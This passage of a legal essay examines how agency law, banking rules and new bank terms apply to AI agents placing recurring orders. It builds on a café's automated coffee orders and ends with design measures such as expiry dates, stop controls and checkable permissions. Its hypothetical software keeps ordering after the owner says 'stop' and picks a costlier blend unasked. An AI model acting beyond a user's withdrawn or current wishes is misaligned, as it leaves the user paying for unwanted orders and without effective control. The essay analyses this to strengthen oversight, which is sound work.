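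*Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910) applied the stricter approach to solicitors. Toynbee expected a defamation claim, instructed the firm Wontner & Sons to defend it, and told the plaintiff's solicitors so in writing. He became insane before she issued her writ, but the firm didn't know, so it accepted the writ, entered an appearance and filed a defence. When it learned of his condition, it told the other side, who asked the court to strike out the defence proceedings and make the firm pay the plaintiff's costs. A court official and then a judge refused to order costs, but the Court of Appeal made the firm pay her costs of the whole action.

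The judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Buckley relied on the implied promise and thought innocence was no defence to breaking it. Mr Justice Swinfen Eady agreed but also stressed the special position of solicitors as officers of the court. A solicitor can always check with the client, whom the opposing side can't contact. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams called the order disciplinary. Warents argues that discipline is the true basis, as the House of Lords later held in *Myers v Elman*, and that courts went wrong when they returned to the implied promise.

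If Warents is right, *Yonge* is weaker authority for people who buy coffee on someone else's behalf. But *Collen* was an ordinary dispute about a farm, so the strict liability of other agents doesn't depend on *Yonge*. Courts also still hold solicitors strictly liable. Hill Dickinson's *Beware the breach of warranty of authority* (2026) describes a claim over an alleged collision between a fishing boat and an oil tanker. The claimant's solicitors said they acted for both the boat's owner and its insurer, but they had taken their instructions through a claims agent in Singapore, and the insurer had never instructed them. The solicitors had acted in good faith but still had to pay the defendants' wasted costs.

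The warranty covers the agent's current authority as well as their authority when appointed. According to the Law Gazette, a solicitor who continues to act for a client warrants that the authority still exists. By analogy, a human buyer would repeat the warranty with each Monday's order, and so would have good reason to check occasionally that the owner still wants the coffee.

American law gives innocent agents more protection. Under the Restatement's notice rule, Mrs Ilbery would still have had authority when she ordered the meat, and the butcher could have claimed from her husband's estate.

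If a human buyer placed the order after the café's owner told her staff to stop, the roaster that had never heard of the café has no claim against the owner, but it can claim from the buyer under the warranty of authority. If the owner's software placed the order and the order counts as her own, the roaster can claim from her and doesn't need the warranty.

If a court applies agency law's tests for authority and excuses the owner because a human agent's authority would have ended, the roaster has a claim against nobody, much like Mrs Ilbery's butcher. This is a serious objection to adopting only the part of agency law that protects users. A court that wants to release the owner from a stale order should also consider who will pay the roaster.

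### Who could stand in the agent's place?

Under the tool rule, the user counts as both principal and agent. This suits the supplier but leaves the user with nobody to claim from.

An intermediary could fill the gap if it took on the job of buying. A firm that orders coffee for cafés and happens to use AI is a legal agent. It owes the owner loyalty and obedience, and if its software ignores her message to stop, the firm has disobeyed her. A shopping platform that only passes orders along is harder to classify. If it tells the roaster that it is ordering on the café's behalf, it might give a warranty of authority, and honestly believing that an old permission still held wouldn't excuse it. But Buckley accepted in *Yonge* that a solicitor could avoid the warranty by saying in advance that he didn't vouch for his authority. A platform could say the same in its terms with suppliers, and a small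 roaster might have little choice but to accept them.

The provider seems the most natural candidate for the agent because it runs the software every Monday and can probably afford to pay. But Google, for example, says the user is responsible for its browsing agent's actions. Such a statement doesn't settle whether a company is an agent, because under section 1.02 of the Restatement that depends on the actual relationship.

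### Mobley v. Workday

One American case has come close to treating a software company as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He says all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination. Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer.

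Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent to proceed. On Mobley's account, the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote and was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. By contrast, Lin said, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent.

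*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, defends her reasoning. Title VII doesn't define "agent", so Chang argues that courts should give the word its common-law meaning, as stated in the Restatement. Employers can't inspect how Workday's software ranks people, but Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control. Employers keep that right because they can turn features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. In Chang's account, whether a company is an agent depends on who has the power to decide. A company whose software rejects applicants before anyone reads their files is an agent, while one that supplies a searchable database isn't. When software only makes recommendations, the answer depends on whether recruiters really consider them or just approve them.

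Despite the essay's title, the possible agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can be sued. The case is therefore compatible with treating the software as a tool. California's 2025 employment regulations similarly define an agent as a "person" who acts for an employer, including through an automated system.

Chang's argument would also give software companies duties they may dislike more than discrimination claims. If Workday is an agent under the Restatement's definition, it presumably owes its customers loyalty and must tell them relevant facts. A court could avoid imposing these duties by reading "agent" more broadly in an anti-discrimination statute than in the common law, but that would weaken Chang's argument.

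The café's provider is a weaker candidate than Workday for most of the Monday orders, because the owner chose the supplier, quantity and price, and the software mainly carries out her criteria. When a run picks the $22 blend, it makes a choice she left open, which brings the provider closer to Workday's position. Chang also discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a journalist recognised within about ninety minutes that ChatGPT had given him false information. Chang treats the journalist as the decision-maker because he wrote the prompt and judged the answer. The café owner also wrote the prompt, but nobody judges the choice before the order goes out.

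No court has yet found that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she held that Workday's liability under those claims would rest on its own conduct and wouldn't depend on its customers being liable.

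Workday is trying to break up the group claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those 15,000 people, and argues that because recruiters make the decisions, a court could judge agency only job by job. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on that last point, a user who wanted to treat a provider as her agent might likewise have to prove agency separately for each order, which would rarely be worth the cost for $800 of coffee.

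### What the software "knows"

Making the provider or the software an agent would also bring in imputed knowledge, a rule that users may not want. Under section 5.03, the law generally treats a principal as knowing any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. In DeMott's example, an art collector named Isabella hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard discovers that someone else has an unregistered claim over the land and doesn't tell her. Isabella takes the land subject to that claim, as if she had known about it.

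An agent can have reason to know something without being certain. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundations but doesn't check for termites because he doesn't want to delay the sale. The law treats the seller as having reason to know about the termites. DeMott justifies this rule by noting that agents often keep quiet about facts their principals would rather not hear. Without it, a principal could profit from that silence, and the other side would have to prove that the principal and agent had a private understanding.

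According to Mik, DeMott warns in her new article that treating AI as an agent could mean its user is legally deemed to know all the material information the AI has. DeMott also thinks this rule might "simplify litigation" by making it easier to prove what the user knew. Mik is wary because the rule was developed with human brains in mind, and information stored in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is hard to extract.

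Suppose the supplier emails the café that one batch of coffee may contain traces of hazelnut. A run opens the email while looking for a delivery date, then places the usual order. The owner never reads the email and serves the coffee to a customer with an allergy. If a human buyer had read it, the customer could argue that the buyer's knowledge should be imputed to the owner. With software, the customer may not need that argument, because the supplier sent the warning to the owner's own address and she arguably should have read it. Imputation would matter more if the warning appeared only on the supplier's website and only the run had visited it. A record of the run could show that it opened the page, so a court wouldn't have to examine the model's weights.

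Messages that the run could have opened but didn't should count against the owner only if the run had read something that called for opening them. The termite example supports this limit, which is the same as the one for notice of the café's closure.

English courts consider where an agent learned a fact, which offers a way to deal with knowledge stored in a model's weights. American courts mostly don't, so they might charge the owner with knowing something the model picked up from an old news story in its training data. In the English case *Société Générale v Tramways Union* (1884), a company's secretary learned at a gathering on the day of a relative's funeral that someone had a claim on shares in the company. The court held that the company had no notice of the claim because he wasn't there on company business. A model's training is similar, since nobody was doing the café's business at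 the time. On this approach, only what a run read while working on the coffee order could count against the owner.

Imputation could also weaken the knowledge requirement for ratification. If the information in the run counted as her knowledge, she would "know" about the blend as soon as the software bought it.

The rule works in only one direction, so courts don't treat an agent as knowing what the principal knows. But a principal can't exploit this by keeping the agent ignorant. If the owner let the task keep ordering on credit when she knew that the café would never reopen and could never pay, she could be liable for misleading the supplier, even though no run had access to those facts.

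### Can hard limits replace the duties?

Desai and Riedl argue that software has less room to disobey than a person, which answers some of these worries. A human buyer with a $900 limit can still spend $1,000. If the café's bank declines any payment above $900, no run can exceed the limit, whatever the model does. For controlling spending, a hard limit is better than a duty because it prevents the loss, while a duty mostly gives the owner a claim afterwards.

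It works much better for some duties than for others.

| What a human agent owes | What a hard limit can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authority | Block other suppliers, larger quantities and higher payments | An unwanted order that is inside every limit |
| Following instructions | End all later runs when a "stop" reaches the scheduler | A "stop" that never reaches it, or an instruction that needs interpreting |
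| Loyalty | Keep the owner's money and data away from outsiders | The provider's own interest in which supplier gets the order |
| Passing on facts | Send the owner a record of every run | Picking out the fact she would want to hear |
| Compensation | Make losses rarer | Paying for the ones that still happen |
| Warranty of authority | Let the supplier check that a permission is still active | Paying the supplier if the permission was invalid |

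The orders sent after "stop" show the weakness in the first row. Each was for 40 kg at $800 from the named supplier, so none of the January limits would have blocked it. Limits are also instructions, and they can become outdated for the same reasons as the prompt. The $900 cap will block an order she needs if coffee rises to $23 a kilo, and the limits will still allow coffee orders if she switches to selling tea.

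Compensation and the warranty both depend on a person or company with money to pay. A provider could supply some of this protection by contract, for instance by promising to refund any order sent after the user was told in its chat that the orders had stopped. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates with its business customers over who will cover this kind of legal risk. A café owner who accepts a provider's standard terms is unlikely to be able to negotiate, so she would get the refund promise only if the provider offered it to everyone.

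## How do banking and brokerage rules deal with standing instructions?

Most disputes over the café's orders depend on what a buyer or a supplier should reasonably have concluded. A bank couldn't easily apply that standard to every payment it handles, so legislators and regulators have set fixed periods and deadlines for many instructions to banks and brokers. These rules cover payments and trades, not whether the owner is bound by a coffee order. But their drafters had to decide how long an old instruction should last, and who should pay if it remains in force after the customer stops wanting it.

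### Old cheques and stop orders

Suppose the owner gives the supplier a cheque for $800 in January, and the supplier finds it in a drawer in August. A cheque is an instruction to a bank, so the bank has to decide whether it still has authority to pay. Under section 4-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank needn't pay a cheque that someone presents more than six months after its date. If it pays in good faith anyway, it can still charge the customer's account. (Certified cheques are an exception, because the bank itself has promised to pay them.)

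According to the official comment in the D.C. Council's *Bank not obliged to pay check more than 6 months old*, the law doesn't force banks to pay a cheque after six months because they regard it as stale and will normally consult the customer first. The law still lets them pay because a bank sometimes knows that the customer wants the payment made, as with dividend cheques. At common law, authority that lapses is gone, whereas a bank keeps its power to pay a stale cheque after its duty to do so ends, and the customer bears the risk that it will.

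A customer who doesn't want an old cheque paid therefore has to stop it. For that revocation to take effect, section 4-403, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Customer's right to stop payment; burden of proof of loss*, requires the order to describe the cheque with reasonable certainty and reach the bank in time to give it a reasonable opportunity to act. If the bank pays despite a valid order, it is liable on the face of it, according to an official comment published by the D.C. Council, but the customer has to prove the loss. An owner who owed the supplier $800 anyway may not have lost anything.

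Customers sometimes get the details of the cheque wrong. Wolters Kluwer's *Problems with the Uniform Commercial Code Rules* reports that most cases about a misstated amount have gone against the banks, because courts see such losses as a cost of doing business. A Florida court was more favourable to the bank in *Capital Bank v. Schuler* (1982).

The stop order also expires after six months, or after only 14 calendar days if the customer gave it orally and didn't confirm it in a record, according to FindLaw's *Customer's right to stop payment; burden of proof of loss*. The customer can renew it for six months at a time. Expiry saves banks from checking cheques against an ever-longer list, but it can surprise customers. If the owner dates a cheque 5 January and stops it on 12 January, her stop order runs out in July. By then the cheque is stale, so the bank doesn't have to pay it, but it still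 may.

An expiry date is much riskier on a withdrawal of permission than on the permission itself. The original instruction can take effect again when a stop-payment order expires, whereas an expired permission authorizes nothing further. Paused AI tasks have the same defect if they resume when the user turns the agent back on.

### When the customer dies

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405*, a bank can keep paying until it knows that the customer has died, or that a court has found the customer incompetent, and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on that knowledge. This protects a bank more than the Restatement's notice rule protects an ordinary agent, because the bank can continue even if it has reason to know of the death, and it gets some time to react once it actually knows.

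Even if a bank knows that a customer has died, it may pay cheques for ten days after the date of death if the customer drew them on or before that date, unless someone who claims an interest in the account orders it to stop. If the owner writes the supplier a cheque on Monday and dies on Tuesday, and the bank learns of the death on Wednesday, it can still pay the supplier the following Monday.

The customer's estate bears the risk of these payments, which is reasonable because a bank can't check every day that its customers are alive, and a cheque written just before a death usually pays a bill that the estate would owe anyway. But the ten-day rule would fit a recurring task badly, because the customer decided on each of those cheques herself while she was alive, whereas a recurring task would keep placing new orders after her death.

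### Regular payments from a personal account

Regulation E, the main federal regulation on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, comes closer to recurring tasks. Under the definitions from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2016), it covers accounts that natural persons hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover the café's business account. Suppose the owner also has a kilo of coffee delivered to her home every Monday, and the roaster takes $20 from her personal account each time.

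The regulation calls this a preauthorised transfer. The eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* requires the roaster to have a written authorisation that the customer has signed or similarly authenticated, and whoever obtains it must give her a copy. An earlier pattern of payments isn't enough. The rule settles how a principal must express assent, and it puts the risk of missing paperwork on the business collecting the money, which can most easily keep a record.

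It also deals with whether an old authorisation covers a new price. If the roaster wants to take $22 instead of $20, the roaster or the bank must send her written notice of the amount and date at least ten days before the payment. She can agree to receive notice only when the amount falls outside a chosen range or changes by more than a chosen sum.

That range only determines when she is told about a payment. A payment outside it will still go through unless she objects, so the range doesn't limit spending the way the café's $900 cap does.

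She can stop the payment by telling her bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days beforehand. For a Monday payment, that normally means by Wednesday. The roaster must send its notice by the Friday before that, so she has about five days to decide. If she phones, the bank can ask for written confirmation within 14 days, and her stop-payment order no longer binds the bank after that if she doesn't send it. Under the CFPB's official comments on the section, the bank must keep honouring a valid stop-payment order if the roaster submits the same debit again.

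If she receives the notice and does nothing, she pays the higher price. Her silence is much better evidence of consent than silence about a run summary she never opened, because she was told the amount in advance and had time to refuse.

An AI agent's payments may not qualify for these protections. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* limits preauthorised transfers to those that need no further action by the consumer, which excludes payments a customer enters each month on a home computer. If an AI agent logs in to its owner's bank every Monday to enter a payment, and the law treats it as her tool, then she has arguably acted herself each time. She would then lose the right to ten days' notice because she used software. A court could avoid this odd result by pointing out that she did nothing on those Mondays, which is the situation the protections were meant for.

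### Giving someone else the card

Regulation E also determines who pays when someone misuses access that the consumer gave them. Under the definition reproduced by Lexaris, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

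Suppose the owner gives her brother her debit card and PIN to buy coffee, and he spends $300 on a bicycle. Under the CFPB's comment, she is "fully liable" for the purchase. If she then tells her brother to stop but doesn't tell the bank, she is liable for his next purchase too.

A supplier relying on apparent authority has to show that its belief was reasonable, but the bank doesn't. The bank can't hear what she tells her brother, and she chose him, so the regulation leaves the risk with her until she uses the simple way it provides to end it. The difference in money can be large, because the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her share of an unauthorised loss, to at most $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days of learning about it.

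Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, so an AI agent doesn't fit the wording. There are at least two ways to apply it. If the software is the owner's tool, she started the transfer herself, so it wasn't unauthorised. If she gave access to the provider, which is a company, the transfer counts as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. She probably bears the cost of a stale payment on either view, but only the second lets her end the risk by calling the bank.

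Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, warns of the opposite result, that banks may have to cover losses from AI agents' mistakes, because the errors they must correct include an "incorrect" transfer as well as an unauthorised one. The "incorrect" category would help a customer whose bank sent the wrong amount, but it is harder to apply when the bank sent exactly what the software requested.

The rules treat theft differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, considers customers who are tricked into handing over access. The official interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained access through fraud or robbery, which answers the argument that these customers must bear the loss because they gave the thief access. That argument is even weaker when a hacker steals the owner's password from her AI provider, because she did not give it to the hacker.

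Credit cards have their own statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which borrows from agency law. Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. If the café's owner dismisses a human buyer who then keeps using the café's credit card, the card issuer can therefore argue, as the coffee supplier can, that the buyer still appeared to have authority.

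### A broker's discretion runs out at the end of the day

The age of an instruction matters more in brokerage, because prices can move quickly while a stockbroker waits to carry it out. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, generally bars a broker from using discretion in a customer's account unless the customer has authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account. The firm must then approve each discretionary order promptly and review the account often, looking for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's finances.

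There is an exception for a customer who orders a definite amount of a particular security and leaves only the time or price to the broker. The customer can give this narrower discretion without a written authorisation, but it ends with the business day on which they gave it. To extend it, the customer has to sign and date a specific written instruction. (Large institutions can also leave certain orders open until they cancel them.)

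Under FINRA's rule, a customer who says on Monday morning "Buy 100 shares when the price looks right" has given the broker until Monday evening. Under the common law, the authority would last as long as a reasonable broker could rely on those words. FINRA's deadline avoids disputes over unrecorded conversations and puts the risk of delay on the broker, who can call the customer again on Tuesday. A broker who trades on Tuesday without asking has broken the rule and may face discipline, although the rule doesn't itself decide whether the customer must keep the shares.

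The café's instruction contains both kinds of discretion. Ordering 40 kg of the usual coffee at up to $22.50 a kilo is like buying a definite amount of a particular share at a price the broker judges acceptable. Choosing a blend because the usual coffee is missing is more like picking a different share, for which FINRA would require written permission and regular review. Even the discretion over price would need the owner's signed and dated statement that it lasts beyond January, and the saved prompt includes no such statement.

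### Banks' new terms on AI agents

In autumn 2026, large American banks began to apply their own rules to customers' AI agents, starting with restrictions on access. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, though customers can still share read-only information through some other services. Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also announced a block.

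The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. Albu notes that they have told regulators AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

In November, Citi added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". This applies even if the agent misreads the customer's instructions, goes beyond them, or leaks the password to someone else. Citi accepts no duty to investigate. The definition of an AI agent excludes Citi's own AI tools but includes software that takes "non-autonomous action", so a simple script could qualify.

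JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have done something similar, according to Song's report for the Korean news site Wikitree (2026), which gives 24 November as the date Wells Fargo's terms take effect. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* announces that its agreement for business customers will include a section on "Client AI Agents" from 14 January 2027.

The idea that customers are responsible for payments by people they give account access to is older than AI agents. A March 2026 version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* already applied it to anyone to whom customers gave their password, even if that person exceeded their permission. Regulation E has a similar rule for a customer who gives a debit card to a brother who then exceeds his permission.

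Citi's section goes further on leaked passwords. Under Regulation E, a stranger who steals a password from an AI provider has no actual authority, and the consumer never gave that stranger access. The section also mentions no way for the customer to end the risk by telling Citi the agent's authority is over. For personal accounts, these gaps may matter less than they seem. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and Citi's sentence on agents that exceed their authority makes an exception for applicable law.

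The café has much less protection because it has a business account. Citi's agreement already makes a business responsible for unauthorised access with its credentials, whether by employees or outsiders. Citi's security checks are meant to confirm that a payment request is authorised, not to catch errors in the request. A stale $800 payment to a familiar supplier, sent with the right password, would pass them.

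PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was considering whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts. Neither report describes a ruling against a bank. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers said that AI agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

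A financial company can also choose to take on more of the risk. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, with cardholders setting spending limits and choosing merchants in advance. American Express may find this easier than Citi would because it helps enforce the limits on those agents.

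### What works without a bank

Several of these ideas could apply to any recurring task. An instruction can have an end date, and discretion over price can end sooner than the instruction. FINRA's distinction between choosing a price and choosing a product works as well for buying coffee as for buying shares. So does Regulation E's sequence of notifying people of a change, giving them time to object, and only then treating their silence as consent. Either the provider or the recipient of the orders could include these features in its terms.

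The actual periods are less useful. Six months may suit a cheque, but a café that buys coffee every week would place 26 orders in that time. Ten days' notice of a price change would also be awkward for the café, because the notice would have to arrive before the previous order.

Other features depend on a bank or broker acting as intermediary. A bank holds the customer's money, has a legal duty to obey a valid stop order, and can usually afford to repay the customer if it doesn't. The person who reviews a broker's trades works for a firm that FINRA can discipline. When the café's task orders coffee on a supplier's website, no regulated business has to approve the order or accept a message to stop it. The AI provider is in the best position to do so, but Regulation E puts the duty to honour a stop order on the bank that holds the account, and a provider doesn't take on that duty just by starting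 the runs.

Even a bank can stop only the payment, not the order. If the owner had been paying for her home coffee by preauthorised transfer and told her bank on Tuesday to block the next one, her $20 would have stayed in her account the following Monday. But the roaster would still have received the order and might have delivered the coffee, and she would then have had to argue with the roaster about whether she owed for it.

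## What do the doctrines suggest for the design of oversight?

In a dispute over a stale order, a court asks what the agent, the supplier and the owner knew at the relevant time. Someone setting up a recurring task can work out in advance what each of them will need to know and arrange for them to learn it in time. The table lists measures of this kind based on five doctrines.

| Doctrine | Measure it suggests | What the measure prevents | What it costs |
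|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts | Check stated conditions just before each act with legal consequences | Orders for a closed café or of the wrong product | Access to more of the user's data, and some wanted orders held up |
| Authority lapses when circumstances change | An expiry date, with renewal by someone who knows the current facts | Forgotten tasks that run for years | Time for each renewal, and a missed order if nobody renews |
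| Revocation takes effect on notice | One stop control that reaches every part and confirms that it did | Orders that go out after the user has said "stop" | Work by the provider and outside services, and the risk of stopping too much |
| Apparent authority lasts while the third party reasonably believes in it | Tell the third party, and withdraw the credentials it accepts | Bills for orders that the third party had no reason to doubt | A message to each third party, and some loss of privacy |
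| Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts | A short report after each run, with time to reject the result | Accepting a purchase by accident | Attention, and a weaker excuse for anyone who ignores the report |

The café owner needs these measures more than someone who employs a human buyer, because she probably has to pay for any order her software sends and has nobody to recover the money from.

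### Checking just before the act

Checks slow a task down, so the designer has to choose which steps need them. The Restatement's focus on acts with legal consequences is a useful guide. Such acts include accepting the supplier's terms and answering an email that asks whether to deliver, as well as sending the order.

Besides the café's opening dates, the run could check just before ordering that the supplier has the usual coffee at a price within the owner's range. If any check failed, it would hold the order and send her a question.

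In their draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and colleagues generalize this timing into the principle that a system should evaluate authority when it acts, not when it issues a credential. They compare the usual practice to a security flaw called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result. A run that waits until Thursday for an answer to Monday's permission prompt has the same flaw, unless it checks the calendar again before it orders.

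No check can be perfectly up to date because, as Bucci and colleagues acknowledge, an order and a withdrawal of permission can cross in transit. But a gap of two seconds is much less risky than one of five months.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that natural language, such as conditions the owner writes into a prompt, is too imprecise to enforce limits by itself. It proposes having an AI model translate the user's sentence into a formal rule, which the user approves and ordinary software enforces. For example, "Only order when we're open" might become a rule that blocks any delivery on a day the calendar marks as closed.

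A rule like that works whatever the model does during the run. But the user may approve a translation that contains a subtle mistake, and South and colleagues warn that instructions can fall out of date as circumstances change. The run also has to read the owner's calendar to apply the rule, so a faulty or hijacked run could leak more information.

### Expiry dates and informed renewal

An expiry date ends a task even when nobody notices that circumstances have changed. For example, recurring tasks that a user creates inside a session of Anthropic's Claude Code expire after seven days. Each task fires one last time and then deletes itself, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". A user who wants a task to continue has to cancel it and create it again.

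If the user lets Claude choose the time between runs, Claude can end the loop sooner, once the work is complete. This resembles the legal rule that an agent's authority ends when the job is done. If a run neither stops the loop nor schedules another run, Claude Code tries once more about 20 minutes later and ends the loop unless that run schedules another.

For work that should last longer, Anthropic suggests desktop tasks or cloud tasks. Its cloud guide explains how to pause or delete a recurring schedule but mentions no expiry date. The seven-day limit therefore covers tasks tied to a session on the user's own computer, where the user is fairly likely to notice them, while a cloud task can keep ordering coffee when the laptop is closed. Users choose cloud tasks because they last, and a payroll report that vanished every week would be a nuisance, which justifies a longer limit but not the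 absence of one.

A fixed expiry date is still a crude substitute for the legal rule. Bucci and colleagues argue that a permission should end when its justification does, however long its creator meant it to last. They treat a finite duration as a practical way to limit the damage from a permission that has outlived its justification. If the café closed at the start of June and the task expired at the end of the month, the café would receive about four unwanted orders, which the weekly check on opening dates would have stopped.

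Renewal has its own legal effect because it is a new manifestation by the owner, and a human buyer could rely on it with much more confidence than on a note from January. But the owner needs current information to decide well. If the request has only a "Renew" button, she may simply repeat January's decision. A better request would list the past three months' orders, the total spent and any change in price, and ask whether the café will close before the next renewal. It should go to whoever now does the café's buying, who may not be the person who wrote the prompt.

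Software often refreshes its login credentials in the background. This shouldn't count as renewal because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, refreshing a credential doesn't re-authorise the work it was for.

If nobody answers the request, the task should normally stop. That would mean an occasional Monday without coffee, though an early reminder would usually prevent it. Some tasks, such as a nightly backup of a firm's records, are more dangerous to stop than to continue. For those, the reminder could go to a second person while the task continues. An instruction to stop, however, should never expire. Otherwise a forgotten task could restart, just as a bank may pay an old cheque after a stop order expires.

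### Stopping every part and telling the supplier

When the café owner typed "stop" in a chat, she could not tell that her message had gone no further than the chat. A better control would reach the schedule, the run in progress, any other programs working for that run and the accounts it uses, and would report the result for each. She might then learn that the schedule is off and no run is in progress, but that the supplier has already accepted Monday's order, so she would know to ring the supplier.

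A control that stops the café's coffee order should still let its milk order continue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, which records who has authorised whom as a network of links and can revoke one link at a time. But a program that buys both coffee and milk would keep its access, so another control would have to limit it to buying milk.

Even if every part of the AI system stops, the supplier may still believe that the café's account can place orders. The stop control could offer to email the supplier and to withdraw whatever the supplier accepts as proof of authority, such as the café's password or stored card. The email needn't give a reason, since a firm may not want its suppliers to know that it is closing or buying elsewhere.

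### Permissions that a supplier can check

An email helps only if someone at the supplier reads it. The supplier's system could instead check whether the owner's permission is still valid.

Many online permissions use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where users let an app see their calendar. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth assumes a person consents at the time. South and colleagues add that one of its main purposes was to let access continue after that person has gone offline. This suits a calendar app, but it also allows a single decision in January to support access in June.

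South and colleagues propose a delegation token, a digital record that the user signs to authorise a particular AI agent. It refers to separate records that identify the user and the agent. It can also state what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a supplier can check whether the user has revoked it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly prefers tokens that name both the user and the agent to the common practice of letting software log in as if it were the user. *AI Identity* adds that when one agent passes a permission to another, the permission should narrow at each step. A newer design in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* uses signed credentials to tie the permission to a specific request.

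South and colleagues expect tokens to reduce the need for apparent authority, because a supplier could confirm a permission instead of judging by appearances. That seems right for impostors and for orders outside the token's limits. Tokens help much less with a forgotten task. An owner who has forgotten her coffee order won't have revoked the token, so the supplier's check would succeed every Monday. Because she signed the token, it also gives the supplier better evidence against her than a stored card does. The expiry date is her real protection, because the supplier's check would show that the token had expired even if she had done nothing.

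They also compare the token to a security procedure under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If two parties agree on a procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. An owner who had revoked her token could try this argument against a supplier that had agreed to check it and didn't. The supplier could answer that the order contained no error and that she had stopped wanting it.

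Google has applied similar ideas to shopping in its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, says Google has donated the protocol to it and released a version that supports "Human Not Present" payments.

Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the AI agent must first repeat back its understanding of what the user wants to buy. The user approves this and confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint. This produces two signed "open" mandates, which contain the user's conditions but no particular purchase. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it signs "closed" mandates for it and presents both kinds. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to check the purchase against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential to check the payment. Both must use ordinary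 code for this, not a language model. The agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

A merchant can also require the user to come back and confirm if it isn't sure it can meet the request, perhaps because the user named no specific product. If the café's supplier used AP2, it could ask the owner directly about the $22 blend.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent complete its task. That works for buying a pair of shoes, but a weekly coffee order has no end point. *ActWithin* (2026) reports that the protocol can also limit total spending and the number of purchases, so the owner could authorise 13 orders and no more than $10,400. After three months, the orders would stop unless she signed again.

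The mandates are strong evidence of what she approved in January, but they don't show what she wants in June. The main specification for version 0.2 describes expiry but no step for withdrawing a mandate early. An owner with seven authorised orders left would find it hard to persuade the supplier that the next one wasn't hers.

Blycha and colleagues go further and propose a register that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person, and software that evaluates the agent's legal authority at every act. This could help a supplier find someone to sue, but an independent body would have to run the register, which is out of proportion to a task as small as a coffee order.

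### Reports that leave time to say no

Ratification depends on what the owner knows, so a report after each run should begin with any fact that could change her mind. For the blend, it might read: "Ordered 40 kg of a blend at $22 because the usual coffee was unavailable. Reply by noon to cancel."

The deadline matters as much as the wording. If she gets the report after the van has left, she can no longer avoid the problem cheaply. The café and the supplier could agree that the supplier won't pack an automated order until noon, much as Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion.

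This protection also leaves the owner with a weaker excuse, because doing nothing after reading a clear report looks like acceptance. A provider worried about complaints might prefer long reports, which prove that the owner received the facts without making it likely that she took them in.

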